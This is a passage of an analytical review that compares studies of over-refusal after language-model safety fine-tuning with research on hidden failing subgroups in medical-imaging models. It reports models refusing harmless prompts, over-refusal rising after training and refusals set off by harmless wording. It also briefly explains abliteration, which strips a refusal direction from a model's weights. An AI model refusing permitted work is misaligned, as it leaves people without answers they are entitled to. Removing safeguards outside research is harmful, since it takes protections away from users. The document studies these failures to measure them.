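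In the later layers of seven trained models, the internal signal that distinguishes one country's answers from another's had reversed. This suggests that training also distorts knowledge, although the researchers ran no base model for comparison. They conclude that training mostly keeps knowledge out of the models' answers to these questions but may also partly damage it. On 9 of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but wrongly, so making them less cautious would not fix those errors.

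The refusal counts contain many errors. Three people reviewed 500 responses that the study's judge model had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer, often after a long disclaimer. Correcting for these errors lowered the average safety tax across all 26 models only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but lowered it from 20.5 to 1.9 for one model, Fanar. A slice search that used the original labels could easily have reported Fanar's long-winded answers as a slice with severe over-refusal.

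### The same question in six languages

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) translated 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They took 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal tests, XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. A typical XSTest prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

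They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. Since the developers of these models have not released versions without safety training, the study used "abliterated" copies. To make one, a developer compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a direction associated with refusing, and removes it from the model's weights. A judge model then compared the two versions' answers for usefulness, with instructions not to reward refusals. The safety cost in a language *L* is

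cost(*L*) = share of comparisons won by the copy without refusals,

with partial credit for narrow wins and ties. The extra cost for that language is cost(*L*) − cost(English).

Averaged over the five other languages, the damage was greater than in English by 19.3 points for Gemma 3, 10.9 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Llama 3.3, but 10.3 points smaller for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues write that speakers of other languages are consistently worse affected than English speakers, but that is clearly true for only two of the four models. They attribute Qwen3's result to its safety training not taking effect outside English. Their figures give this little support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the harmful test prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

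"Cost" is also a slightly misleading name. Two equally useful models would score 50%, but Gemma 3 scored 17.5% in English and about 37% in the other languages. The judge therefore preferred the original Gemma to its abliterated copy in every language, though by less outside English. Removing the refusal direction evidently made the copy worse in other ways, and the comparison between languages is valid only if that damage is similar in each. Yoon and colleagues tested this with 300 ordinary prompts unrelated to safety. Gemma 3 still scored 6.2 points higher outside English, about a third of its original gap, while Qwen2.5's gap disappeared. When they compared only answers of similar length, the original gaps shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. A real difference probably remains for both models, but it is smaller than first reported.

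Refusals account for most of the difference on only one of the three tests. Averaging the study's results over the five languages gives these gaps from English, in percentage points:

| Test | Gemma 3, extra refusals | Gemma 3, extra cost | Qwen2.5, extra refusals | Qwen2.5, extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.0 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| OR-Bench | 5.8 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 14.5 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 20.0 | 24.0 | 10.8 | 14.2 |

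Each additional refusal per hundred prompts can add at most about one point of cost, so refusals could explain most of the gap on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are closest to the line between safe and harmful. On XSTest, refusals could explain at most 1 of Gemma 3's 14.3 points. The rest came from answers the judge rated less useful, usually because they were less practical or covered less.

These differences can be minor. In one English example, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test security cameras, and the judge slightly preferred the abliterated copy because its checklist also mentioned testing the alarm connection and keeping records. Safety training probably didn't teach the original model to leave those out. A single small preference like this is very weak evidence of a pattern, though many in the same direction may still reveal a real one.

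To check the method without abliteration, Yoon and colleagues trained two models from the same base, Qwen3-8B. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples, plus 20,000 more ordinary examples for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. This time the cost was highest in English, at 57.9%, and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They excluded Korean because the small models wrote broken Korean. The abliteration method gave a similar pattern for the released Qwen3 32B, with 57.4% in English and 47.9% in other languages.

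That agreement is good evidence that the pattern for Qwen3 isn't an artifact of abliteration. It doesn't support the claim that other languages are harmed more, since English was harmed the most in both cases. The two trained models also differ in more than safety, because swapping multilingual examples for English ones changed the mix of languages and the style of the answers. This may be why the judge preferred the safety-trained model outside English.

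### Arabic models before and after training

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusals directly, before and after they fine-tuned five models. Their test had 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. Training on refusals alone was a disaster, with every model refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 steps. Mixing in ordinary questions and answers worked much better:

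| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% → 16.5% | 86.2% → 92.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% → 14.0% | 74.7% → 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 79.6% → 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% → 22.6% | 71.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% → 18.6% | 69.9% → 92.4% |

The researchers chose the best training mix for each model using the same test that produced these results, so the results are somewhat flattering. Over-refusal still roughly doubled in three models and fell in the two that specialize in Arabic. An average over all five would not show whether it rose or fell in a particular model.

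The study also tested Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Llama 3 refused 49.6% of harmless Arabizi prompts before training and 57.1% after, an increase of 7.5 points, compared with 11.4 points on the main test. A search of the trained model alone would rank Arabizi first because it had the most refusals, although training apparently did more harm on the main test. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different prompts and the judge that labelled refusals was right only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi.

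### How the scoring decides which slices appear

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 harmless questions correctly on each of three topics before refusal training, and its answers average 8 out of 10 for quality. After training:

- on household poisons, it refuses 30 questions and is as accurate as before on the other 70;
- on drug interactions, it answers everything but gets only 65 right;
- on self-defence law, it answers everything and gets 80 right, but its answers are too vague to use.

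| Score | Household poisons | Drug interactions | Self-defence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts as an error | 80% → 56% | 80% → 65% | 80% → 80% |
| Refusal left out | 80% → 80% | 80% → 65% | 80% → 80% |
| Refusal counts as not wrong | 80% → 86% | 80% → 65% | 80% → 80% |
| Quality of answers given | 8 → 8 | 8 → 7 | 8 → 5 |

The household poisons slice ranks worst if refusals count as errors, disappears if they are left out, and looks like an improvement if they count as correct. The problem with self-defence law shows up only in the quality grade. If the damage is missing from the scores, no clustering algorithm can recover it from them.

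People use the third score, sometimes for good reasons. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on factual questions and counted a refusal as acceptable, since a model that declines to answer hasn't made anything up. On that score Qwen3.5-4B beat Gemma 3 12B by 85.0% to 82.8%, but it declined 10.1% of the questions, while Gemma declined 0.7%. If refusals count as errors, Gemma leads by 82.1% to 74.9%.

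Their separate test of over-refusal has the opposite limitation. It asks harmless questions that sound risky and records whether the model engages with them. This identifies models that refuse too much, but a model could score 100% with answers as vague as those on self-defence law. Scores ranged from 67.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A search for damage should therefore use at least two change scores for each question, one for refusal and one for answer quality, and look for slices in each. A combined score is useful for measuring the user's overall loss. But a refused question has no answer to grade, so changes in quality can be measured only on questions the model answered both before and after training. If training makes the model refuse most questions on a topic, the few it still answers may be a poor guide to its answer quality on that topic.

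### What the preset groups miss

The researchers chose the main groups in these studies in advance: tiers of sensitivity, countries, languages and scripts. Groups chosen this way have clear names, and a handful of planned comparisons produces fewer false alarms than a search through hundreds of possible groups. Yoon and colleagues also used translation to test the same 300 prompts in every language, so a difference between languages can't come from a difference in topics.

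But a preset group can be too broad for its average to describe the topics within it. Within the sensitive tier, Zahraei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models refused 42% of the time on three questions about LGBTQ+ issues and only 7% of the time on three about racial and ethnic tolerance.

Preset groups can also miss a problem entirely. Three language models rated all 864 survey questions for sensitivity, and 71 questions had low ratings but high refusal rates. The researchers attribute these refusals to a lack of ability rather than excessive caution, and they may well be right. Comparing sensitive questions with benign ones would not have revealed these 71 questions, but a search that ranked clusters by refusal rate might have. To find out whether training caused the refusals, the search would also need scores for each question from before training.

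It would also need a suitable embedding. Zahraei and colleagues looked for features inside several models that respond to particular languages or countries. The best feature for Arabic was active on 94% of Arabic prompts regardless of country, and the features for individual countries were far weaker. Clusters built from such a model's internal activity would probably separate the languages first and make other differences hard to see. With translated prompts, this is easy to avoid by embedding only the English version of each question, clustering by topic, and then comparing the languages within each topic. That could find, say, a loss confined to medical questions in Thai, which neither a language average nor a topic average would isolate. Tools that search for differences between two models without preset groups could also help.

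The existing tests are too small for this, however. The OR-Bench-Hard sample has 46 prompts about illegal activity but only 2 about hate, so it provides almost no evidence about over-refusal on hate-related topics in any language. Even if the 300 prompts were divided evenly into ten topics, each combination of topic and language would have only 30. If the change scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.5, each group's average would have a standard error of about 9 points. Among 60 combinations, one or two would show a loss of 18 points or more by chance. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve the standard error, so a useful search would need thousands of prompts in each language.

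## Chest X-rays: the collapsed-lung detector that relied on chest drains

The refusal studies mostly compared groups that researchers had chosen in advance. Some years earlier, radiologists had faced the question of what such groups miss. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tried preset groups, an expert's review of errors, and automatic clustering in a single study, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They also popularized "hidden stratification", a term from genetics, for when a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently.

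### A good average and a bad subgroup

The main example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The model was a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known classifier. Its data came from NIH-CXR14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions.

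The model gives each image a score for how likely a collapsed lung is. The usual summary of such scores is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an image.

The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half of the patients who didn't have the condition, it detected 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without.

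This is the opposite of what patients need. Doctors have already found and treated the collapsed lung in a patient with a drain, so an alarm adds almost nothing, but a patient without one may have a life-threatening condition that nobody has noticed. The alarms were also correct less often for patients without drains (60%, compared with 90% for patients with drains).

If both groups of patients face the same comparison images, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

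AUC = *p* × (AUC with drains) + (1 − *p*) × (AUC without drains),

where *p* is the share of collapsed lungs with drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put that share at 80%. At 80%, the AUC for untreated patients could fall by another 10 points and the overall figure would drop by only 2.

The gap doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, because untreated collapses may simply be harder to detect. They are often small, and radiologists miss them too. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran a stronger test on another public copy of CheXNet, using 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down. They compared untreated collapsed lungs with images of patients who had a chest drain but no collapsed lung. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the collapse. When the collapsed lungs had drains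 and the comparison patients didn't, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. Even for untreated collapses of more than 2 cm, the AUC was only 0.55. Reliance on the drain can explain this result, but difficulty can't, because collapses that large aren't subtle.

Other detectors have the same weakness. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on a different collection, CheXpert, and got an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. But the weakness isn't inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial detector on 2,557 studies that three specialist radiologists had checked. Its AUC was 0.981 for ordinary collapsed lungs, with no meaningful drop in any subgroup they examined, including one defined by chest drains.

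### Labelling subgroups, reviewing errors and clustering

The most direct way to find a weak subgroup is to list the subgroups in advance, label them in the test data and measure each one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. They applied it to a hip-fracture detector with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures a radiologist had labelled subtle. The subtle group contained about 4 of the roughly 12 missed fractures, though it made up only 6% of all fractures.

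They attribute the cervical result to rarity, which is less convincing because subtrochanteric fractures, lower down the bone, were even rarer and the detector caught 95.7% of them. But there were only 29 such cases, so one more miss would lower that figure by more than three points, and the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Their experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, is better evidence about rarity. They trained a classifier to recognize 20 broad categories, each containing five narrower ones. After they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4. The corresponding drops for mountains and their broad category were 19 and 5 points.

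They also ran a check that any search for weak subgroups should include. Some groups will look worse than others by chance, however the data are divided, so they shuffled the narrow labels within each broad category and measured the variance in performance again. It fell by 66% on average. This means most of the original variance was real, but the shuffled groups still showed about a third as much variance as the original ones.

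Like the preset groups in the refusal studies, these subgroups are clearly defined, and a professional body could agree on the definitions once for everyone, but the list can never be complete. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin-disease dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still lacked some important visual subgroups. They propose testing only subgroups that are medically dangerous and on which the model is likely to do badly. This is sensible, but their list for a collapsed-lung detector includes patients without chest tubes, and they already knew about the problem with chest tubes when they proposed it.

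The team learned of the problem through what the study calls error auditing. A radiologist reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The team labeled drains across the test set and calculated the separate AUCs only after this review.

The pattern must have been fairly easy to see. At the threshold described above, the model missed about 1% of cases with drains and 15% of those without. If 20% of all cases had no drain, they would make up nearly 80% of the missed ones, which a specialist could spot in a few dozen images. An auditor needs to recognize the pattern but doesn't have to guess the subgroup beforehand. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon concede that an audit catches only fairly large effects. A rare subgroup might account for only one missed image, which would look like an isolated mistake.

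The last method was clustering, which takes few resources to run and doesn't depend on a particular expert noticing something first. But a person still has to interpret the clusters, and the method can work only if the model's internal numbers separate the subgroup from everything else.

### How the clustering worked, and where it failed

The study used k-means, one of the simplest clustering algorithms. It starts with *k* points as centres, assigns every image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle. The full procedure was:

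1. Take all test images from one class, such as every collapsed lung, and record the model's internal features for each image just before the final output.
2. Run k-means on these features four times, with *k* set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each *k*, consider only clusters with more than 100 images, and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, return the one whose centres are farthest apart.

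The researchers then checked how common each known subgroup was in the two clusters:

| Class and subgroup | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung: drains | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores: bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes: forest | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects: lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Abnormal bones: metalwork | 29% | 26% | 11% |
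| Abnormal bones: joint degeneration | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The drain result is impressive for such a simple method. Drains were visible in most of the low-error images but in few of those in the high-error cluster. However, the researchers already had drain labels when they evaluated the clusters, so the experiment doesn't show that someone starting from the clusters alone would have noticed this difference.

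The high-error cluster probably also contained only a minority of the untreated patients. If there were only two clusters, the percentages imply that it held about 6% of the collapsed lungs and roughly a quarter of those without drains. With more than two, the figures don't determine the share. A cluster like this could reveal the cause of a problem but badly understate how many patients the problem affects.

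Clustering clearly failed on the bone X-rays, which shows that a large gap in performance doesn't guarantee it will find the groups responsible. The dataset, MURA, labels each study as normal or abnormal. The AUC was 0.98 for abnormal cases with metalwork, such as surgical implants, but only 0.76 for those with joint degeneration. That gap of 0.22 is larger than the 0.17 gap between patients with and without chest drains, yet the two clusters differed by only 3 percentage points in their share of metalwork cases and 4 in their share of joint degeneration cases.

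The minimum cluster size may explain part of this. The bone test set had only 714 cases, and metalwork made up 11% of the abnormal ones, so the procedure would have ignored a cluster of only metalwork because it would have had fewer than 80 images. But cluster size can't explain the result for joint degeneration, which was far more common. Another problem is that a model's features don't necessarily separate the subgroups. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues plotted their model's features, collapsed lungs with and without drains overlapped more than collapsed lungs and other scans did. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that training pushes networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, even though that variation may explain a failure.

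Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the clustering a first attempt and left open whether automatic methods would ever replace slow human review.

### A new search finds ECG cables

Olesen and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024 with a more refined method. Like the k-means procedure, it starts from the classifier's own features and clusters patients with and without the disease separately. Before clustering, they add a layer that compresses the features to 128 numbers, and train only that layer to make the same diagnosis. The layer should therefore keep whatever affects the diagnosis, rather than whatever varies most across the images, as ordinary compression does. That suits a search for shortcuts, the misleading cues that a model uses to reach its answer.

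A Gaussian mixture model then forms the clusters, and a statistical criterion chooses how many there should be. To rank them, the method uses the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − true answer)²,

where the true answer is 1 for disease and 0 otherwise. A healthy patient whom the model gives a 90% chance of disease adds 0.81 to the total, while one given a 10% chance adds 0.01. The method also resamples each cluster many times to get a range of plausible scores, then picks as worst the cluster whose range has the highest lower end. A small cluster with a few unlucky errors is therefore unlikely to come top.

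Olesen and colleagues applied the method to classifiers trained on NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert, and it pointed to drains in both. The models gave higher probabilities of collapsed lung to images with drains, regardless of the patient's sex or whether the patient had the condition. They did worst on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. (One sentence in the paper reverses the share of drains in the worst slices, but it conflicts with these results and is probably a slip.) The problem was already known, and the researchers had drain labels to help them recognize it.

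The search also turned up something new. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the researchers looked at the best and worst slices and suspected that ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor, made the difference. To check, they labelled 100 random images from each of four slices:

| Patients | Worst slice, with cables | Best slice, with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
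| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The detector does badly on healthy patients with cables, and it does badly on sick patients more often when they have no cables, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce. Finding this took only 400 labels, because the researchers used the slices to decide where to look. This is the best argument in either study for automatic search, since nobody had to suspect heart monitors before the search began.

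Still, the evidence shows only that cables are correlated with the errors, not that the model uses the cables. Patients on a heart monitor differ from others in many ways, such as how ill they are and whether they can stand for an X-ray. The labellers also weren't medical experts, although cables are not hard to recognize.

### Testing a suspected cause by rebalancing the data

Earlier research had found that collapsed-lung detectors performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each, and nobody had explained why. Olesen and colleagues suspected that chest drains were the reason.

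In the CheXpert data, about half of both the men and the women with collapsed lungs had chest drains. But among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Since a drain raises the model's score, this difference would plausibly give men a higher false positive rate than women.

So the researchers compared AUCs for men and women twice, once in the natural data and once in data balanced to make drains equally common in both sexes. The difference was statistically significant in the natural data (p < 0.001) but not in the balanced data (p > 0.1). They concluded that drains explain a large part of the gap.

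That is probably right. Rebalancing is much stronger evidence than finding more drains in a bad cluster, because it changes the suspected cause and tests whether the effect goes away. But a non-significant difference may still be real, and the significance tests compared results from ten overlapping resamplings of the data rather than ten independent groups of patients. Balancing drains may also balance factors that tend to accompany them, such as other illnesses, which Olesen and colleagues acknowledge as an alternative explanation. A useful control would be to balance an irrelevant property in the same way and check that the gap remains.

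In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 42.8% of women, so the same shortcut would be expected to help the detector detect collapsed lungs more often in men. The researchers had no drain labels for the other NIH patients, so they couldn't run the full check. The cause matters more than the gap because a single fault could put men at a disadvantage in one dataset and women in another. Someone who saw only the two gaps might look for two separate explanations.

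### How common were the drains?

Those NIH figures are also far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported for collapsed lungs in the same collection. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 still stands, but the discrepancy matters for estimating how large the neglected group was and how well an average could hide it.

Olesen and colleagues point out the disagreement and warn that their labels may not be representative. The labels came from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), for which two people without medical training marked the drains. They started with 3,709 images and kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. Dropping the other 166 can't explain the discrepancy, because even if all of them had contained drains, the overall share would have been only about 50%.

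A likelier explanation is that the two sets contain different patients. Cheplygina and colleagues excluded every image that a radiologist had already labelled for drains, and all other images of the same patients. They also found that a drain detector trained on the non-expert labels did about as well on the radiologist's labels, which makes widespread mislabelling less likely.

The 80% figure may be too high for the images used to calculate the AUCs. Putting 0.87, 0.94 and 0.77 into the weighted-average formula gives a drain share of about 60%, and the detection rates at the fixed threshold imply a similar figure. The formula assumes that both groups were compared with the same images, so the mismatch could mean that the researchers also split those images by whether they showed a drain. 80% is therefore not a firm estimate of the share of collapsed-lung patients who have drains.

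### What carries over to a safety fine-tune

Good results on an easy majority can hide failures on a small, important group in the same way after safety fine-tuning. A safety-trained model might answer thousands of ordinary health questions well but refuse the few people who urgently need to know whether they have taken too much of a medicine.

Language models also learn similar shortcuts. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, which a model can learn to treat as a reason to refuse. The study used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from such requests and treated the remaining text as potential triggers. In the model's internal representations, harmless questions it refused were closer to these triggers than harmless questions it answered. This suggests that clustering on a fine-tuned model's features could help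 find at least this kind of damage.

Researchers can test such a cause more directly in text than in X-rays. It is hard to remove a drain from an image without changing anything else, which is why Olesen and colleagues had to rebalance their data. With text, a tester can reword a harmless question to remove the suspected trigger, then see whether the model still refuses.

Some damage may also be easier to undo than it looks. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a detector on data in which most collapsed lungs had drains and most other images didn't. On test cases that broke this pattern, its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Adjusting the scores separately for images with and without drains raised the AUC to 0.73 without retraining the network. The network must still have encoded signs of the disease that its final scores didn't reflect,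 much as a language model can still encode an answer it doesn't give. But on cases that followed the pattern, the adjustment lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73, and it can only be used when it is known which patients have drains.

Another important difference is that a patient either has a collapsed lung or doesn't, whereas people can disagree about whether an answer is a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled the same responses, and any two of them agreed on between 90% and 95%. If fine-tuning changes the refusal rate by a few percentage points, that change is within the range of their disagreement. Medical labels have errors too. The original labels in the bone dataset included only 60% of the joint degeneration that a radiologist later found, but the radiologist could correct them against a fact about the patient.

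The X-ray studies also examined each detector without an earlier version to compare it with. A safety fine-tuned model has one, so a search can use change scores. But the search must then choose which model's features to cluster, a choice the X-ray studies never faced. Fine-tuning may have rearranged the features, and the damaged questions may be close together in one version and far apart in the other.

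Finally, a radiologist can easily recognize a chest drain and judge almost any chest X-ray, but no single person can judge the answers to harmless questions about Thai medicine, household chemicals and self-defence law. The pattern would usually be less obvious as well. In the earlier example, a fine-tuned model lost 60 correct answers on 200 questions about storing household chemicals. If random changes also broke 5% of the other 9,800 answers, the slice would account for about 11% of the broken ones. Someone who read 50 of the broken answers would see five or six about chemicals, scattered among more than 40 on other topics.

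## Later medical imaging studies: stability and missed failures

Olesen and colleagues could find the chest-drain shortcut because their classifier's features separated patients with drains from patients without them. Later studies examined what a search misses when the features don't separate the failing group, and whether a second search returns the same groups as the first.

These studies offer different kinds of evidence. If a method recovers a subgroup that already has labels, it can find subgroups people had already thought of. Recovering a planted failure shows that it can find something hidden, though researchers usually make planted failures easy to see. A slice has to be tested on images from new patients to show that it isn't a quirk of the images used to find it.

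### Failures that a network's features may not show

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that clustering a network's features can miss failures because training teaches the network to ignore irrelevant variation. If the later layers discard traces of which machine took an X-ray, images from a machine associated with errors may be scattered among many clusters, and none will stand out.

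This can't be entirely right, because a network that discarded every trace of the machine would do equally well on images that differed only in those traces. But a weaker version holds. If a machine produces a blurry image that hides the signs of a small amount of fluid around the lung, the network's features for that image will resemble those of a healthy patient. A search among sick patients would put the image in a cluster with other cases that look healthy, including sharp images of very mild disease. The cluster would have a high error rate, but its images would not all come from the same machine.

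The researchers therefore clustered the images without using the network at all. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail and grain (high frequencies). For each frequency *r*, they calculated

*P*(*r*) = average strength of the waves with frequency *r*, over all directions.

This gives each image a profile that depends on factors such as sharpness and scanner noise. The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation of their profiles, so it depends on the profiles' shapes and not on overall brightness. One weakness is that the researchers first shrank every image to a height of 224 pixels, which probably removed some of the fine detail that distinguishes one machine from another.

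The researchers trained separate detectors for atelectasis, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), each on about 39,000 CheXpert images. The test images came from CheXpert and three collections not used for training: MIMIC-CXR, NIH-CXR14 and the Spanish collection PadChest. Each test set had 256 to 1,386 images, half of them with the condition.

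In the first experiment, the researchers pooled the four collections and divided the images into between 2 and 10 groups, using 50 random seeds. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same size and share of sick patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. But the detectors also did much better on some collections than others. For atelectasis, the AUC was 0.888 on PadChest and 0.739 on MIMIC-CXR. A method that only separated the collections would therefore also have produced more variation than the random groups.

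The second experiment avoids this problem by clustering each collection separately. The researchers merged all clusters of fewer than 10 images into one outlier group and compared its AUC with that of the whole test set:

| Condition | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | +0.043 | −0.209 | −0.041 |
| Consolidation | −0.072 | −0.190 | −0.021 |
| Pleural effusion | +0.036 | −0.127 | −0.190 |

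The outliers did worse in seven of nine cases, by an average of 0.086 across all nine. Two older methods for detecting unusual images picked out groups that averaged only 0.025 and 0.032 below the whole. On CheXpert, which the detectors were trained on, the outliers did about as well as the rest.

An unusual profile is therefore a useful but fallible warning sign on images from a new hospital, since two of the three PadChest outlier groups did better than average. It's less clear that the study found slices. The outlier group consists of leftover images that needn't resemble one another, and the researchers could not readily explain its performance by anything visible in the images or by patients' demographics. For pleural effusion in the NIH data, they report an AUC of 0.645 for their worst slice and 0.824 for the worst group by age, sex or view. The outlier group's AUC is also exactly 0.645,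 so the worst slice appears to be the outlier group.

The study also makes no comparison with existing slice discovery methods, only with random groups, groups from patient records, and the two detectors of unusual images. Nobody clustered the same X-rays by the network's features to check whether the failures disappeared, so the blind spot argument remains a plausible hypothesis. The experiments also used no planted failures or known machine faults. They show that performance varies with the spectral profile on other hospitals' patients, but not why.

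### Groups that survive a change of seed

Clustering algorithms often start from random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. Changing the seed can produce different groups. A developer who repairs a slice that disappears on the next run has probably wasted the effort.

Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, dealt with this by combining many runs. They studied two models, EchoNet and PanEcho, that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. They tested both models on 4,010 videos of 1,208 patients, none of which had been used to train either model. EchoNet's estimates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average and PanEcho's by 6.3.

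The researchers took features from four networks: the two models themselves, one that recognizes the camera angle and one that outlines the pumping chamber. They clustered each set of features under many seeds and settings, then merged the results with a technique called evidence accumulation. In its usual form, this scores each pair of scans by

similarity = runs in which the two scans share a cluster / all runs,

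and a final clustering uses these similarities. Scans that ended up together by luck in one run will have a low score.

This is a sensible safeguard, but the article puts its stability analysis in a supplement, and the main results do not report how often each slice recurred. Stability is also limited evidence of a real failure. If the features strongly separate scans from two ultrasound machines, those two groups will appear in every run, even if the models do equally well on both.

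A better reason to take these slices seriously is that people could recognize what was in them and both models performed poorly on them. One slice contained scans made with a contrast agent, an injected substance that makes the heart's chambers easier to see. The average error on these scans was 14.8 points for EchoNet and 8.3 for PanEcho. EchoNet estimated an ejection fraction between 50% and 70% almost regardless of the true value. Its public training data contain no contrast scans, which would explain this. Another slice contained poor or ambiguous views, on which the models' average errors were 8.3 and 8.4 points.

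Weaker hearts may explain some of the extra error. Patients in the contrast slice had an average ejection fraction of 51.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rest, and both models were generally less accurate on weak hearts. That could account for much of PanEcho's modest increase, though hardly for EchoNet's. Kabra and colleagues also found and tested the slices on the same scans. They used a 5% significance level for each cluster, so about one harmless cluster in twenty would appear significant by chance.

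In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead repeated the search on chest X-rays with different seeds and gave each image the average accuracy of the groups it had fallen into. This gives a steadier estimate of how far to trust the model on a given image. But the average no longer refers to any one group, so a developer can't use it to identify what to fix.

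### Flagging unreliable readings

Kabra and colleagues also tried to predict which heart scans the models would misread. This part did use new patients. They trained a predictor on 70% of the patients, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%. The predictor estimates the error on a new scan from the errors on the training scans with the most similar features. If the predicted error is too high, the system withholds its reading.

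EchoNet's features worked best for both models:

| Share of studies kept | EchoNet, average error | PanEcho, average error |
|---|---|---|
| All, no flagging | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

Flagging helped EchoNet, but it did not help PanEcho until the system withheld far more than a tenth of the readings. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the system with flagging used only the video with the lowest predicted error from each study, while the baseline averaged all of them. Part of the improvement could therefore come from choosing a better video.

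This test did not use the slices. It shows that the features contain information about errors, but a doctor who knew only that contrast scans were risky might do better or worse than the predictor.

The results also give mixed evidence for the blind-spot argument. PanEcho's own features did not help predict its errors. When they were used for flagging, its error averaged 5.75 points across all levels of flagging, the same as with no flagging, while EchoNet's features lowered it by 0.54 points. This would be expected if PanEcho's training had removed traces of whatever made a scan difficult. But EchoNet's own features were the best of the four at predicting its errors. Kabra and colleagues suggest that PanEcho's errors may instead be spread thinly over many kinds of scan. If so, no clustering would find them.

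### What the embedding has to contain

The two explanations would look the same to someone running a search, and the worked example from earlier shows why. Fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy by 30 points on a slice that made up 2% of the test and raised it by about 0.6 points elsewhere. If a share *s* of a cluster's questions comes from the damaged slice, the expected change in the cluster is

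−30*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) points.

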